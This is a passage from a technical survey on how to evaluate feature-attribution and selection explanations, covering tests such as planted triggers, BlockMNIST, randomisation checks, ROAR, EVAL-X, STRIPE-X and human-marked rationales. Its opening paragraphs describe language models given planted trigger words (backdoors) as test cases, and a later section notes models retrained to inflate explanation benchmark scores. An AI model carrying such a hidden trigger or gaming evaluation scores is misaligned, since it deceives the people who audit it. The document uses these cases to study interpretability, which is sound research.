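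Lee and colleagues trained a Llama language model with about a billion parameters to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Deleting each word in turn and measuring the effect put only 8% of the total score on the trigger. In a second version, which responded to the trigger more reliably but was worse at other tasks, the same method put 100% there. The trigger's share rose from 6% to 67% with Shapley value sampling and from 2% to 37% with LIME, but never passed 4% with integrated gradients. The low scores for the first version are hard to interpret, because we can be less certain that the trigger drove the predictions of a model that responds to it less reliably.

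The same problem can arise for features inside a network. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a language model with a planted trigger for French output. Some features in its late layers can have high attribution because they help produce the French text, even though changing them doesn't control the triggered behaviour.

### Gradients that mark an empty block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST to test explanations when the relevant region changes position between images. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains the same meaningless pattern every time. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

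Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that each contained a digit and a meaningless block, with the digit at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blacking out the meaningless block almost never changed their predictions, yet their gradients highlighted both blocks. When the researchers put the digit at the top of every image, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They concluded that gradients also highlight places where the relevant feature appears in other images, which they call feature leakage.

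To see how this happens, suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, matching the label, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five always gives the right answer, and its gradient is 1 for each of them, wherever the signal is. Shah and colleagues proved that an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer can likewise have equal gradients at every position where a signal could appear and zero gradients elsewhere.

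The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since putting a signal in an empty position would change the sum. But it reflects which positions matter across all inputs, rather than which matter for the input being explained. In the small example, multiplying each gradient by its feature's value leaves only the position that holds the signal. Another remedy was adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand small hostile changes to its input. The gradients of networks trained this way highlighted only the digit.

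### Randomised weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the explanations before and after. An explanation that stays the same after all the weights are randomized cannot depend on what the network learned.

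Gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were randomised, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces a prediction back through the network, barely changed even when every layer was random. Its output closely resembled that of an edge detector, which uses no model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible, but the signed scores lost their correlation with the originals almost as soon as randomisation began. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit.

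Passing the randomization test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that uninformative maps easily get high scores, because the score depends only on how much a map changes. It also found that strongly active parts of a network tend to keep contributing after the layers above them are randomized, so even a faithful explanation should change only partly.

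Whether a method fails the test can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed on them. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but it is better at detecting methods whose output doesn't depend on the model than at ranking the other methods.

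Once trained, a selector such as L2X's uses only the input, so randomising the model's weights would not change its selections. To test it, researchers would have to retrain it on the randomised model. Even then, a selector that encoded the new outputs in its choice of features would change its selections and pass the test.

### Simple models and real ones

Hand-built networks and invented trigger words are simpler than most of what a model learns from real data, and Lee and colleagues accept that results on such networks may not carry over to ordinary ones. Carmichael and Scheirer argue, however, that ordinary neural networks contain more interactions than their test models, so an explainer that fails on the test models should not be expected to succeed on ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues claim more narrowly that a single failure disproves that a method works for every model of a certain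 type, though passing a test doesn't prove that it does.

The narrower claim is safer because simple models are not always easier to explain. In the conflict test, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on a trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-built network concentrates the conflict in units whose gradient drops to zero, whereas training spreads it over many units. Carmichael and Scheirer likewise found larger errors on smooth additive models than on additive neural networks. A failure on a constructed model therefore shows that a method has a real flaw, but not how often that flaw matters in practice. The planted-feature tests of Zhou and Bastings give better evidence on this point because they used networks trained in the ordinary way.

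There is much less evidence about selection methods than about attribution methods. It consists of tests of L2X on the beer-rating network and of two rationale models on planted articles. None of these studies included INVASE, REAL-X or Hide&Seek. The planted articles also can't be used to test whether a selector leaves out switch features, because each informative article predicts the label by itself. Bastings and colleagues used two-word cues that could test this, but only with attribution methods.

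## Scores that judge a selection by how well it predicts

For most models in use, nobody knows the correct explanation of a prediction. Researchers therefore judge a selection indirectly, by how well a model predicts the output from the selected features or how much worse it predicts without them. These scores differ in which model makes the prediction and whether that model has learned to handle partial inputs.

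### Running the original model on part of the input

The simplest scores hide some features and run the model under explanation on the rest. Let $\tilde{x}_S$ be the input with a stand-in value for every feature outside $S$, and let $\hat{y}$ be the class that the model predicts for the full input. Post-hoc accuracy, which Chen, Song and colleagues used to test L2X, is the share of $n$ inputs for which the predicted class stays the same:

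$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_y f_y\big(\tilde{x}^{(i)}_S\big) = \hat{y}^{(i)}\Big].$$

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two finer scores with the ERASER datasets. Both use $f_{\hat{y}}$, the model's probability for the class it originally predicted:

$$\text{sufficiency} = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x}_S), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x}_{\bar{S}}).$$

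Sufficiency keeps only the selection, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness removes the selection and keeps the rest ($\bar{S}$), so higher is better. Researchers often average each score over selections of several sizes.

The toy loan model estimates a 0.7 probability of default for the applicant with missed payments and high debt. Suppose the stand-ins are "no missed payments" and "low debt".

| Selection | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
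|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0 | 0.1 |
| Debt | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0.7 |

Selecting only missed payments gets a perfect sufficiency score but a poor comprehensiveness score, because the model uses debt instead when the payment record is hidden. Post-hoc accuracy is the same for all three selections, since each keeps the estimate above the bank's limit of 0.5.

Sufficiency scores can also be negative. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) searched for selections with the best possible scores. On a dataset of questions about clinical trials, its best method reached an average sufficiency of about −21 percentage points, which means the model was much more confident in its prediction given a fraction of the text than given all of it. The formula ranks such a selection above one that leaves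 the probability unchanged, so it rewards leaving out evidence against the predicted class.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A text with most of its words blanked out is an out-of-distribution input for a model trained on whole texts. The usual objection, from the researchers who proposed the retraining test ROAR, is that the model's confidence may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. Hase and colleagues think this objection is incomplete, since for a single trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the fall. In their view, the model's response to an unfamiliar input is a problem because it depends on things the model never learned from data, such as its random starting weights.

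They illustrate this with a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Hiding the only word leaves a blank token, which never appeared in training. Each word's comprehensiveness is the model's probability for that word minus its probability for the blank. Suppose a model gives "superb" a 95% probability of being positive. The word scores 0.45 if training happened to leave the blank at 50%, but 0.05 if it left the blank at 90%, even though the model treats the word the same way in both cases.

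The choice of stand-in also matters in practice. Hase and colleagues hid random words from two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and compared five ways of hiding them. On film reviews, replacing each hidden word with a vector of zeros left BERT's accuracy up to 10 points lower than replacing it with a special mask token. Filling the gaps with plausible words from another language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, even though it produces the most natural-looking text.

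Their remedy is to train the model on partial inputs from the start. Each training batch includes a second copy of every text with 50% to 95% of its words hidden at random. This lowered accuracy on whole texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and raised accuracy on partial texts by up to 22.9 points.

The extra training also changed which explanations scored best. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Anchors scored better than LIME on sufficiency for ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0 points, where lower is better), but LIME scored better for models with the extra training (27.1 against 31.0).

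Part of that reversal may be real, because the extra training changes the model. In the salary example, a model trained with the annual figure hidden half the time may learn to use the monthly one. The remedy therefore suits someone who is about to train a model, but not an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

### Retraining without the selected features

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR, short for remove and retrain, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed the highest-ranked features from every training and test image, then trained a new model and measured its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the explanation scores. By this measure, many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

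ROAR can penalise a correct explanation because the retrained model can use information that the original ignored. For example, a model may use only annual salary when the data also include monthly salary. If ROAR removes annual salary, the retrained model predicts just as well from monthly salary, and the explanation that correctly named annual salary gets the worst possible score.

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues identified another source of distortion. Attribution methods give negative scores to features that lower the probability of the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so those with negative scores remain, and a new model can learn a great deal from them.

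Even a part of the object can get a negative score. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to three classes, and a feature then adds 1 to its internal score for "kite", 2 to its score for "parachute" and nothing to the third. When the model exponentiates the internal scores and divides the results by their total, the probability of "kite" falls from 0.33 to 0.24, even though the feature raised its internal score.

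Cai and colleagues tested three gradient-based methods on three image datasets. They first used ROAR, removing the highest-ranked 90% of each image and retraining the network, and all three methods scored worse than random. When they instead kept only the highest-ranked 10% and retrained on that, integrated gradients came first on every dataset. A version that retrains only the network's final layer, on a tenth of the training images, is about 100 times faster. With this version, integrated gradients did well on one large network, ResNet-50, but scored barely better than random on another, a Swin Transformer.

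The argument for the reversed test is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to score best on theoretical grounds, and they treated the test's agreement with that expectation as evidence for the test. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that the same method did about as well as guessing when they used it to infer how a model responds to small changes.

A new model retrained on only the selected features could also learn to predict the label from which features were selected, rather than from their values. L2X's own predictor learned to identify a digit from the position of one selected pixel, so a network retrained on those one-pixel images could do the same. Jethani and colleagues made this objection to retraining on masked inputs in general. Freezing all but the final layer limits the model's ability to learn such an encoding, but Cai and colleagues did not test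 for it.

Removing the selection does not solve the problem either. In the three-bit example, the output usually copies $a$ or $b$, depending on the switch $c$, and the explanation shows only the copied bit. Without that bit, the other two give no information about the output, so the explanation gets ROAR's top score even though it omits the switch.

Puli and colleagues proved this and extended the result to FRESH, a related procedure for text that deletes words instead of masking them. The original FRESH trains a classifier on the selected words, but their proof covers a version that predicts from the words that were not selected. The original version would have the same problem in this example, because guessing that the output equals the shown bit is right 90% of the time, which matches the accuracy possible with all three bits.

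### EVAL-X: an evaluator that never trains on the selections

EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced with REAL-X, also trains a new predictor, but on random masks instead of the selections it will evaluate. As with REAL-X's predictor, a coin flip determines whether each feature is kept or hidden during training. EVAL-X uses the trained network only for scoring. The network predicts the label from each selection, and the score is its accuracy or average log probability. Because it never trained on the selector's masks, it could not have learned their code.

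The researchers applied it to handwritten digits and to chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. For each method, they chose the smallest selection that kept the method's own accuracy within five percentage points of that of a model given the full image. The full-image model's accuracy was 97.8% on digits and 78.0% on X-rays. BASE-X is the jointly trained comparison method from the earlier tests. All figures are percentages.

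| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 74.3 | 51.7 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 70.3 |

On digits, L2X scores the same as a predictor that always guesses the most common digit. On X-rays, the three jointly trained methods score close to random guessing. The X-ray test set had only 300 images, so the differences between those three mean little, but REAL-X's lead of at least 16 points is far too large to be chance.

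However, a score can fall under EVAL-X for reasons other than encoding. INVASE selected mostly the same pixels for every digit. If the pixels had been exactly the same, the selection could not have encoded anything, and a perfect evaluator would have matched INVASE's own predictor. The 43-point gap must therefore come from small differences between the masks, errors in the evaluator, or both.

Errors are plausible because the evaluator, like REAL-X's predictor, is almost never trained on very small selections. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar scores, but 784 pixels have too many subsets to repeat that comparison for all of them. REAL-X also has an advantage in this test because its selector was trained against the same kind of predictor as the evaluator.

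The choice of prediction metric also affects how clearly the scores separate two methods. On the artificial dataset Syn4, REAL-X always selected the switch feature and L2X usually missed it, yet their accuracies under EVAL-X were almost equal, at 68.6% and 68.4%. Their AUROCs, which are based on the ranking of the predicted probabilities, differed more, at 0.774 and 0.742.

EVAL-X never runs the original model, so it avoids giving that model strange inputs. Hase and colleagues object that its scores may therefore not reflect how the original model works. For example, the monthly salary predicts the output as well as the annual salary does, so EVAL-X gives both the same score, whichever one the model uses. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can distinguish the two, but only by running the model on applications where the two salaries don't match, and its training data contained no such applications.

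### Weak and strong detection of encoding

Puli and colleagues distinguished two levels of protection against encoding. A score is a weak detector if it never gives the best possible score to an explanation that encodes. It is a strong detector if it scores every non-encoding explanation higher than every encoding one. ROAR and FRESH are not even weak detectors, as the three-bit example showed. EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one.

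The three-bit example shows why, with EVAL-X measured as the average natural logarithm of the probability given to the true output. A perfect evaluator that receives only the copied bit gives the output that matches it a probability of 0.7, and that output occurs 90% of the time. The score is

$$0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.44.$$

The same calculation for other explanations gives the third column below. Scores closer to zero are better.

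| Bits shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The copied bit and $c$ | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The copied bit | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Under EVAL-X, the encoding explanation scores below the full input, as weak detection requires, but above both explanations that always show one fixed bit. Someone who used EVAL-X to choose among one-bit explanations would therefore choose the encoding one.

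STRIPE-X, the score in the last column, adds a penalty for encoding. The penalty is the information that the method's choice of features, marked by $E_v$ as in the definition of encoding, gives about the output once the reader knows the selected values, averaged over explanations:

$$\phi(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\big[I(E_v; y \mid x_v = a)\big], \qquad \text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\phi(e).$$

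For the copied bit, $\phi$ is about 0.10 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Puli and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 20 in their experiments, and that weight lowers the explanation's score from −0.44 to about −2.48.

The penalty is zero for any explanation that does not encode. Such an explanation predicts the output at least as well as no features would, so its score is never below $-H(y)$, the negative entropy of the output, which is −0.69 for a balanced yes-or-no output. If the estimates are accurate, a score below $-H(y)$ means the explanation encodes.

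In the three-bit example, any weight above about 2.5 pushes the copied bit below the line. The weight must be larger for an explanation that encodes less information. The theorem guarantees that a large enough weight exists for each pair of explanations, but not that one weight works for every pair, so with $\alpha$ fixed at 20, a method that encodes only slightly could still outrank one that does not encode.

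STRIPE-X also measures encoding rather than relevance. It ranks "always $a$" far above the copied bit, although $a$ has no effect on the output for half of the inputs. Among one-bit explanations, one that selects the same bit for every input scores best. An explanation needs room for two bits to both show the switch and score well.

### How estimation error changes the scores

These calculations assume known probabilities. For real images the probabilities are unknown, so researchers have to train one network to predict the label from partial inputs and another to predict the method's selection, both with and without access to the label.

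Puli and colleagues did this for the four-patch images in which a colour determines which of two animal patches supplies the label (cat or dog). Higher scores are better in every column.

| Explanation | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same animal patch | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position encodes the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
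| Patch whose appearance suggests the label | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Relevant animal without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

The ranking matches the theory. ROAR gives two encoding explanations the same score as the complete explanation, EVAL-X ranks those two above the fixed patch, and STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69.

The sizes of the scores are less reassuring. The colour and the relevant animal fully determine the label, so a perfect evaluator would give the complete explanation a score of 0, but its actual score was −0.34. That error is much larger than the gap of 0.07 between the complete explanation and the two best encoding explanations.

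The measured penalty was also far too small, at 0.46. If the colours and animals are independent and equally common, showing the relevant animal without the colour encodes about 0.22 nats, which should give a penalty of 4.3 at a weight of 20. The encoding was strong enough for STRIPE-X to detect anyway, but the same degree of error could hide a weaker encoding.

Errors can also lower the scores of good explanations. The complete explanation does not encode, yet it lost 0.04 to a penalty that should have been zero. The large weight multiplies any such error by 20.

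Puli and colleagues also point to an experiment on retina photographs in which small explanations scored higher than the full image. They attribute this to an inaccurate evaluator. A selector trained against such an evaluator can learn to exploit its errors, as in the earlier example where the selector got a perfect score from pure noise.

### When the score becomes the target

If a score really measured the quality of an explanation, the best method would be to search for the explanation with the highest score. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) pointed out that occlusion, a simple existing method, already does this for two scores. Occlusion removes each word in turn and records the change in the prediction, so it is automatically the best method by any score that checks the effect of removing one word at a time.

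For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they used a beam search. It tries every word as the most important, keeps the 100 best options, tries every second word for each, and continues until it has ranked every word in the sentence. The table gives results for a RoBERTa model on film reviews, with both scores averaged over every selection size.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
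|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Zhou and Shah considered Goodhart's law, the worry that a measure stops being informative once people optimise it. They report that the search also did well on average by other scores, was competitive in tests with known answers, and showed no strong sign of exploiting the model's weaknesses. They conclude that more people should use the search.

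Hase and colleagues allowed each method about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. Random search, which tries random selections and keeps the best one, had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. LIME did better on comprehensiveness in most comparisons. A good sufficiency score is weak evidence for the theory behind a method if random trial and error can do as well.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that changing a model can sharply improve its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores while its predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stay the same. The selected words alone look different from a whole text, and so does the text without them. A model can learn to recognise each case, then answer confidently when it receives only the selection and uncertainly when it receives only the rest.

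They also raised EVAL-X scores with a simple method that encodes the label, even though EVAL-X is meant to detect such methods. This does not contradict the proof of weak detection, which applies only to explanations with the best possible score under a perfect evaluator.

These findings are compatible. Zhou and Shah found that searching for a good score on a fixed, ordinary model can produce reasonable explanations. But the scores are much less trustworthy when whoever reports them can also train the model, or when only one of the methods being compared optimised the score.

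### The case against ideal explanations

Comparing each selection with an ideal explanation would also avoid this problem, but Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue against it in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. Such a reference is rarely available for a real model, and one taken from the data may not fit the model, because two models trained on the same data can use different features. A single reference for all inputs also misses differences between individual predictions. They object to scores based on altered inputs too, because the model may not have been trained on anything similar.

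Their alternative, AXE, uses only real inputs. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds other inputs with similar values for those features, and predicts the model's output from its outputs for those neighbours. The score is the share of correct predictions.

The objection to references from the data is sound, and it applies to the tests on Syn1 to Syn6. It is weaker when researchers build or train a model so that they know which features it uses. AXE also cannot check whether an explanation selects those features. If one feature duplicates another that the model uses, both give the same neighbours and the same score. In the noise-free three-bit example, three-quarters of inputs with $a = 1$ have an output of 1. With enough neighbours, a majority vote is therefore right whenever the explanation shows the copied bit, so the explanation gets a perfect score even if it omits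 the switch.

### Why faithfulness scores can disagree

Even with a known model and no estimation error, different scores can favour different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues proved this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a score called infidelity. Infidelity tests whether a list of feature scores $\phi$ predicts how the model's output $s$ changes when someone perturbs the input by $I$:

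$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Their example has four yes-or-no features, all set to 1, and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The proof compares three explanations and uses the top two features of each to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Feature scores | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
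|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation does best on each score. The first explanation matches the effect of removing each feature separately, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, so that explanation has the worst sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the output more than removing any other pair, from 20 to 1. Adding a feature never lowers the output in this example, so the disagreement between the scores does not depend on an erratic model.

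Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the three scores is simply wrong. A list of selected features could mean that these features are enough for the prediction, or that the prediction depends on them, and each score tests a different claim. Choosing a score requires deciding which altered inputs to compare, what change in the output would support the explanation, and how to combine the results.

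How an explanation will be used can settle some of these choices. The researchers examined a procedure from staff at the US bank Wells Fargo for writing the notices that lenders send to applicants they refuse. The procedure takes the difference between the refused applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant, uses Shapley values to divide it among groups of features, and reports the groups with the largest shares.

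It is fairly clear that the reference applicant should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should help the applicant see where the application fell short. One example method in the official guidance also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure permits such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at a favourable level, the 75th percentile, on every feature.

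It is harder to decide how to treat features that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the two features that act together, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4, more than correcting either listed reason would. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

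Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this notice but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty. Correcting one would leave the penalty in place, so both would appear irrelevant. The rules require the notice to give the actual principal reasons, but they do not specify how to divide a joint effect. A lender therefore has to justify separately how it divides the effect, because a high score on one criterion does not justify that choice.

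## Comparison with human judgement

Researchers also compare selections with human judgement in two ways. In one, people rate a selection or use it to guess the model's output. In the other, people mark the words or image regions that support the correct answer, and researchers measure how much a method's selections overlap with those marks. Both measure how plausible a selection seems to people, rather than how faithfully it identifies the features that drive the model's prediction.

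### People who rate or use selections

Jethani and colleagues showed two radiologists 50 chest X-rays from the test set used for EVAL-X. For each X-ray, the radiologists saw the regions that four methods had selected, in random order. They ranked the four selections by whether each gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart, with ties allowed. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. REAL-X must have come first, or tied for first, in at least 92 of the 100 rankings.

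Doctors can diagnose an enlarged heart by comparing its width with that of the chest cavity. REAL-X selected regions around the margins of the heart, while the other methods left out many of the important pixels. If a method encodes the prediction in its choice of regions, a jointly trained predictor can read that code but a radiologist can't, so this test penalises encoding.

However, the radiologists judged whether a person could make the diagnosis from the selection, not which regions a model used. The selections could also differ in size, and a larger one shows a radiologist more of the image. L2X always selected ten patches, while a penalty determined the number for the other methods.

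Chen, Song and colleagues tested L2X with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw ten words that L2X had selected from a film review and judged whether the review was positive or negative. Across 500 reviews, their judgement matched the model's prediction 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people who read whole reviews. In a second test, with a different model and one selected sentence per review, the figure was 77.4%. These percentages exclude reviews whose selected words seemed neutral, so such selections did not count against L2X.

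The slight advantage of ten words over the whole review may not be a good sign, because L2X's selector reads the review before it chooses. It can pick words whose tone matches the model's answer, like "terrible" in the earlier film review, and workers would guess correctly from such a word even if the model had relied on others. A selector can therefore score well on this test through prediction-based encoding, although not through a code based on position, which people can't read.

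A similar test of VIBI produced much lower figures. Bang and colleagues used five words per review, included only reviews that the model had classified correctly, and let workers answer "positive", "negative" or "neutral". The answers matched the model's 44.7% of the time for VIBI, 35.6% for L2X, 34.2% for a gradient method and 33.8% for LIME. Random guessing would match 33% of the time. The model never answers "neutral", so every such answer counted as a mismatch. That rule and the use of fewer words may explain much of the drop in L2X's result from 84.4% to 35.6%, though the two studies also used different models. Bang and colleagues used 200 reviews for VIBI and 100 for each of the other methods, so part of VIBI's lead could be due to chance.

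They also asked 16 graduate students to rate, on a scale of 0 to 5, how well four selected patches captured the key characteristics of a handwritten digit. VIBI averaged 3.5, the gradient method 3.4, L2X 1.9 and LIME 1.4. L2X scored low even though its own predictor had matched the classifier on most images, so a selection that works for a trained predictor can still look poor to a person.

None of these tests included a selection made by a human expert, which would show how high a good explanation can score. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) added one. The paper's model predicts from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. In ten cases, one legal expert marked the passages that supported a violation. A second expert then judged both these passages and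 those selected by two automatic methods on whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

The automatic selections scored well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness but differed substantially from the experts' reasons. The model may rely on text with little legal relevance, or the methods may misidentify the text it relies on. The experts' judgements aren't enough to tell which, and ten cases with one judge are a small sample.

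### Overlap with human marks

The second design needs a measure of overlap. Suppose people marked words 1 to 10 of a text and a method selected words 6 to 15. Half of the selected words are marked (precision), and half of the marked words are selected (recall). Token F1 combines the two, as in the earlier formula, and equals 50%. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the 5 shared words by the 15 that appear in either set, which gives 33%. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which studies hate speech, converts this figure into another score:

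$$\text{IoU-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}.$$

The result is 50% again, because for a single text this formula is algebraically the same as token F1. Reporting both adds no evidence.

Paranjape and colleagues compared the text their method selected with the text people marked, using five ERASER datasets and a set of beer reviews. The table gives token F1 in percent. The last column is for a version that learned from human marks on a quarter of the training texts.

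| Dataset | Whole text | Penalty with a target length | Sparse prior | Trained on some marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 33.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 63.9 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 29.1 | 21.7 | 24.9 | 54.0 |
| Film reviews | 35.1 | 22.8 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 11.8 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 19.2 |
| Clinical trials (Evidence Inference) | 6.4 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
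| Beer reviews | 38.4 | 49.3 | 53.1 | – |

The sparse prior beat the penalty on every dataset, but on two of them it scored lower than using the whole text. The scores on clinical trials are low partly because only 51.8% of the passages given to the model contained any human-marked text. The researchers also used human marks to tune their models, so even the versions that didn't train on the marks were not fully independent of them.

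Training selectors on human marks raised their overlap with those marks on every dataset where marks were available. The task score, however, rose by 4.1 points on fact checking and fell by 1.8 points on the yes-or-no questions. Once a selector has learned to copy human marks, its agreement with them is weak evidence about what drives the prediction.

The passages people mark as evidence can also reveal the correct answer. On film reviews, a model trained and run only on the marked passages scored six points higher than one that read the full text. People had marked passages that support the correct answer, so the marks may leave out evidence against it, as an attribution method does when it uses the true label.

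More recent methods have raised the overlap, but a gap remains between agreement and prediction. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, found that a selector soon settles on a narrow set of choices, so the predictor never learns to evaluate the alternatives. Their method randomly swaps about 30% of the selected words for unselected ones during training. This raised F1 by 1.2 to 8.7 points over the standard method on six sets of beer and hotel reviews.

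On the appearance of beers, the predictor was 81.5% accurate, and its selections had an F1 of 72.0% against the words people marked. On the cleanliness of hotels, accuracy was 97.3% but F1 was only 38.3%, and about 70% of the selected words were ones people had not marked. Some of this mismatch comes from length, since the method selected about 15% of each text and people marked about 9%. A selection of that length that included every marked word would still have had a precision of about 58%.

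Liu and colleagues also trained a predictor on random selections, much as REAL-X does, before training the selector. This failed on the beer reviews, and they attribute the failure to the large share of irrelevant words in a random selection.

People don't always agree on which words to mark. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Learning to Explain: Supervised Token Attribution from Transformer Attention Patterns* (2026) reports 0.84 for the sentiment of film reviews, 0.64 for whether sentences are grammatical and 0.46 for hate speech. For the first two tasks, annotators checked words that a language model had proposed, which may have increased their agreement. *Disagreeing Rationales* keeps the differences between annotators by giving each word a graded mark based on how many of them chose it.

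### Agreement without faithfulness

If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation should look wrong to people. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts cancer from radiology reports and has learned to use the hospital's name. An explanation that shows the name is correct about the model, but it would have no overlap with the symptoms a doctor would mark. Showing those symptoms instead would score well against the doctor's marks but hide the model's use of the hospital's name.

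Training can also make explanations look better while changing little about what the model does. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, placed pictures of clothes on photographs and added a cue that often matched the type of clothing. The cue was a coloured square, a kind of background or a tint over the whole image. Networks learned to use the cue, and their accuracy fell when it was random in the test images.

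The researchers then tried to correct the networks in two ways. Training them to keep their gradients within the outline of the clothing raised the share of attribution there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with random cues rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything but the clothing removed raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The researchers chose the strength of each correction by the networks' accuracy on the random-cue test, so these gains are probably overstated.

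This experiment used gradients, but the problem is at least as serious for a selector that explains a separate model. A selector trained only on human marks would match people's selections equally well whichever model it was supposed to explain.

*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) found a similar mismatch across models. RoBERTa models were among those that agreed most with human marks, but they often scored poorly on circuit retention, a measure of how well a small part of a network preserves the network's behaviour. Several BERT models showed the opposite pattern. This evidence is less direct, because circuit retention doesn't test whether the marked words caused a prediction.

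### When the predictor sees only the selection

Rationale models such as Paranjape and colleagues' seem to avoid this problem because the predictor receives only the selected text. Many researchers therefore treat that text as the explanation by definition, which *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2022) argues is a mistake.

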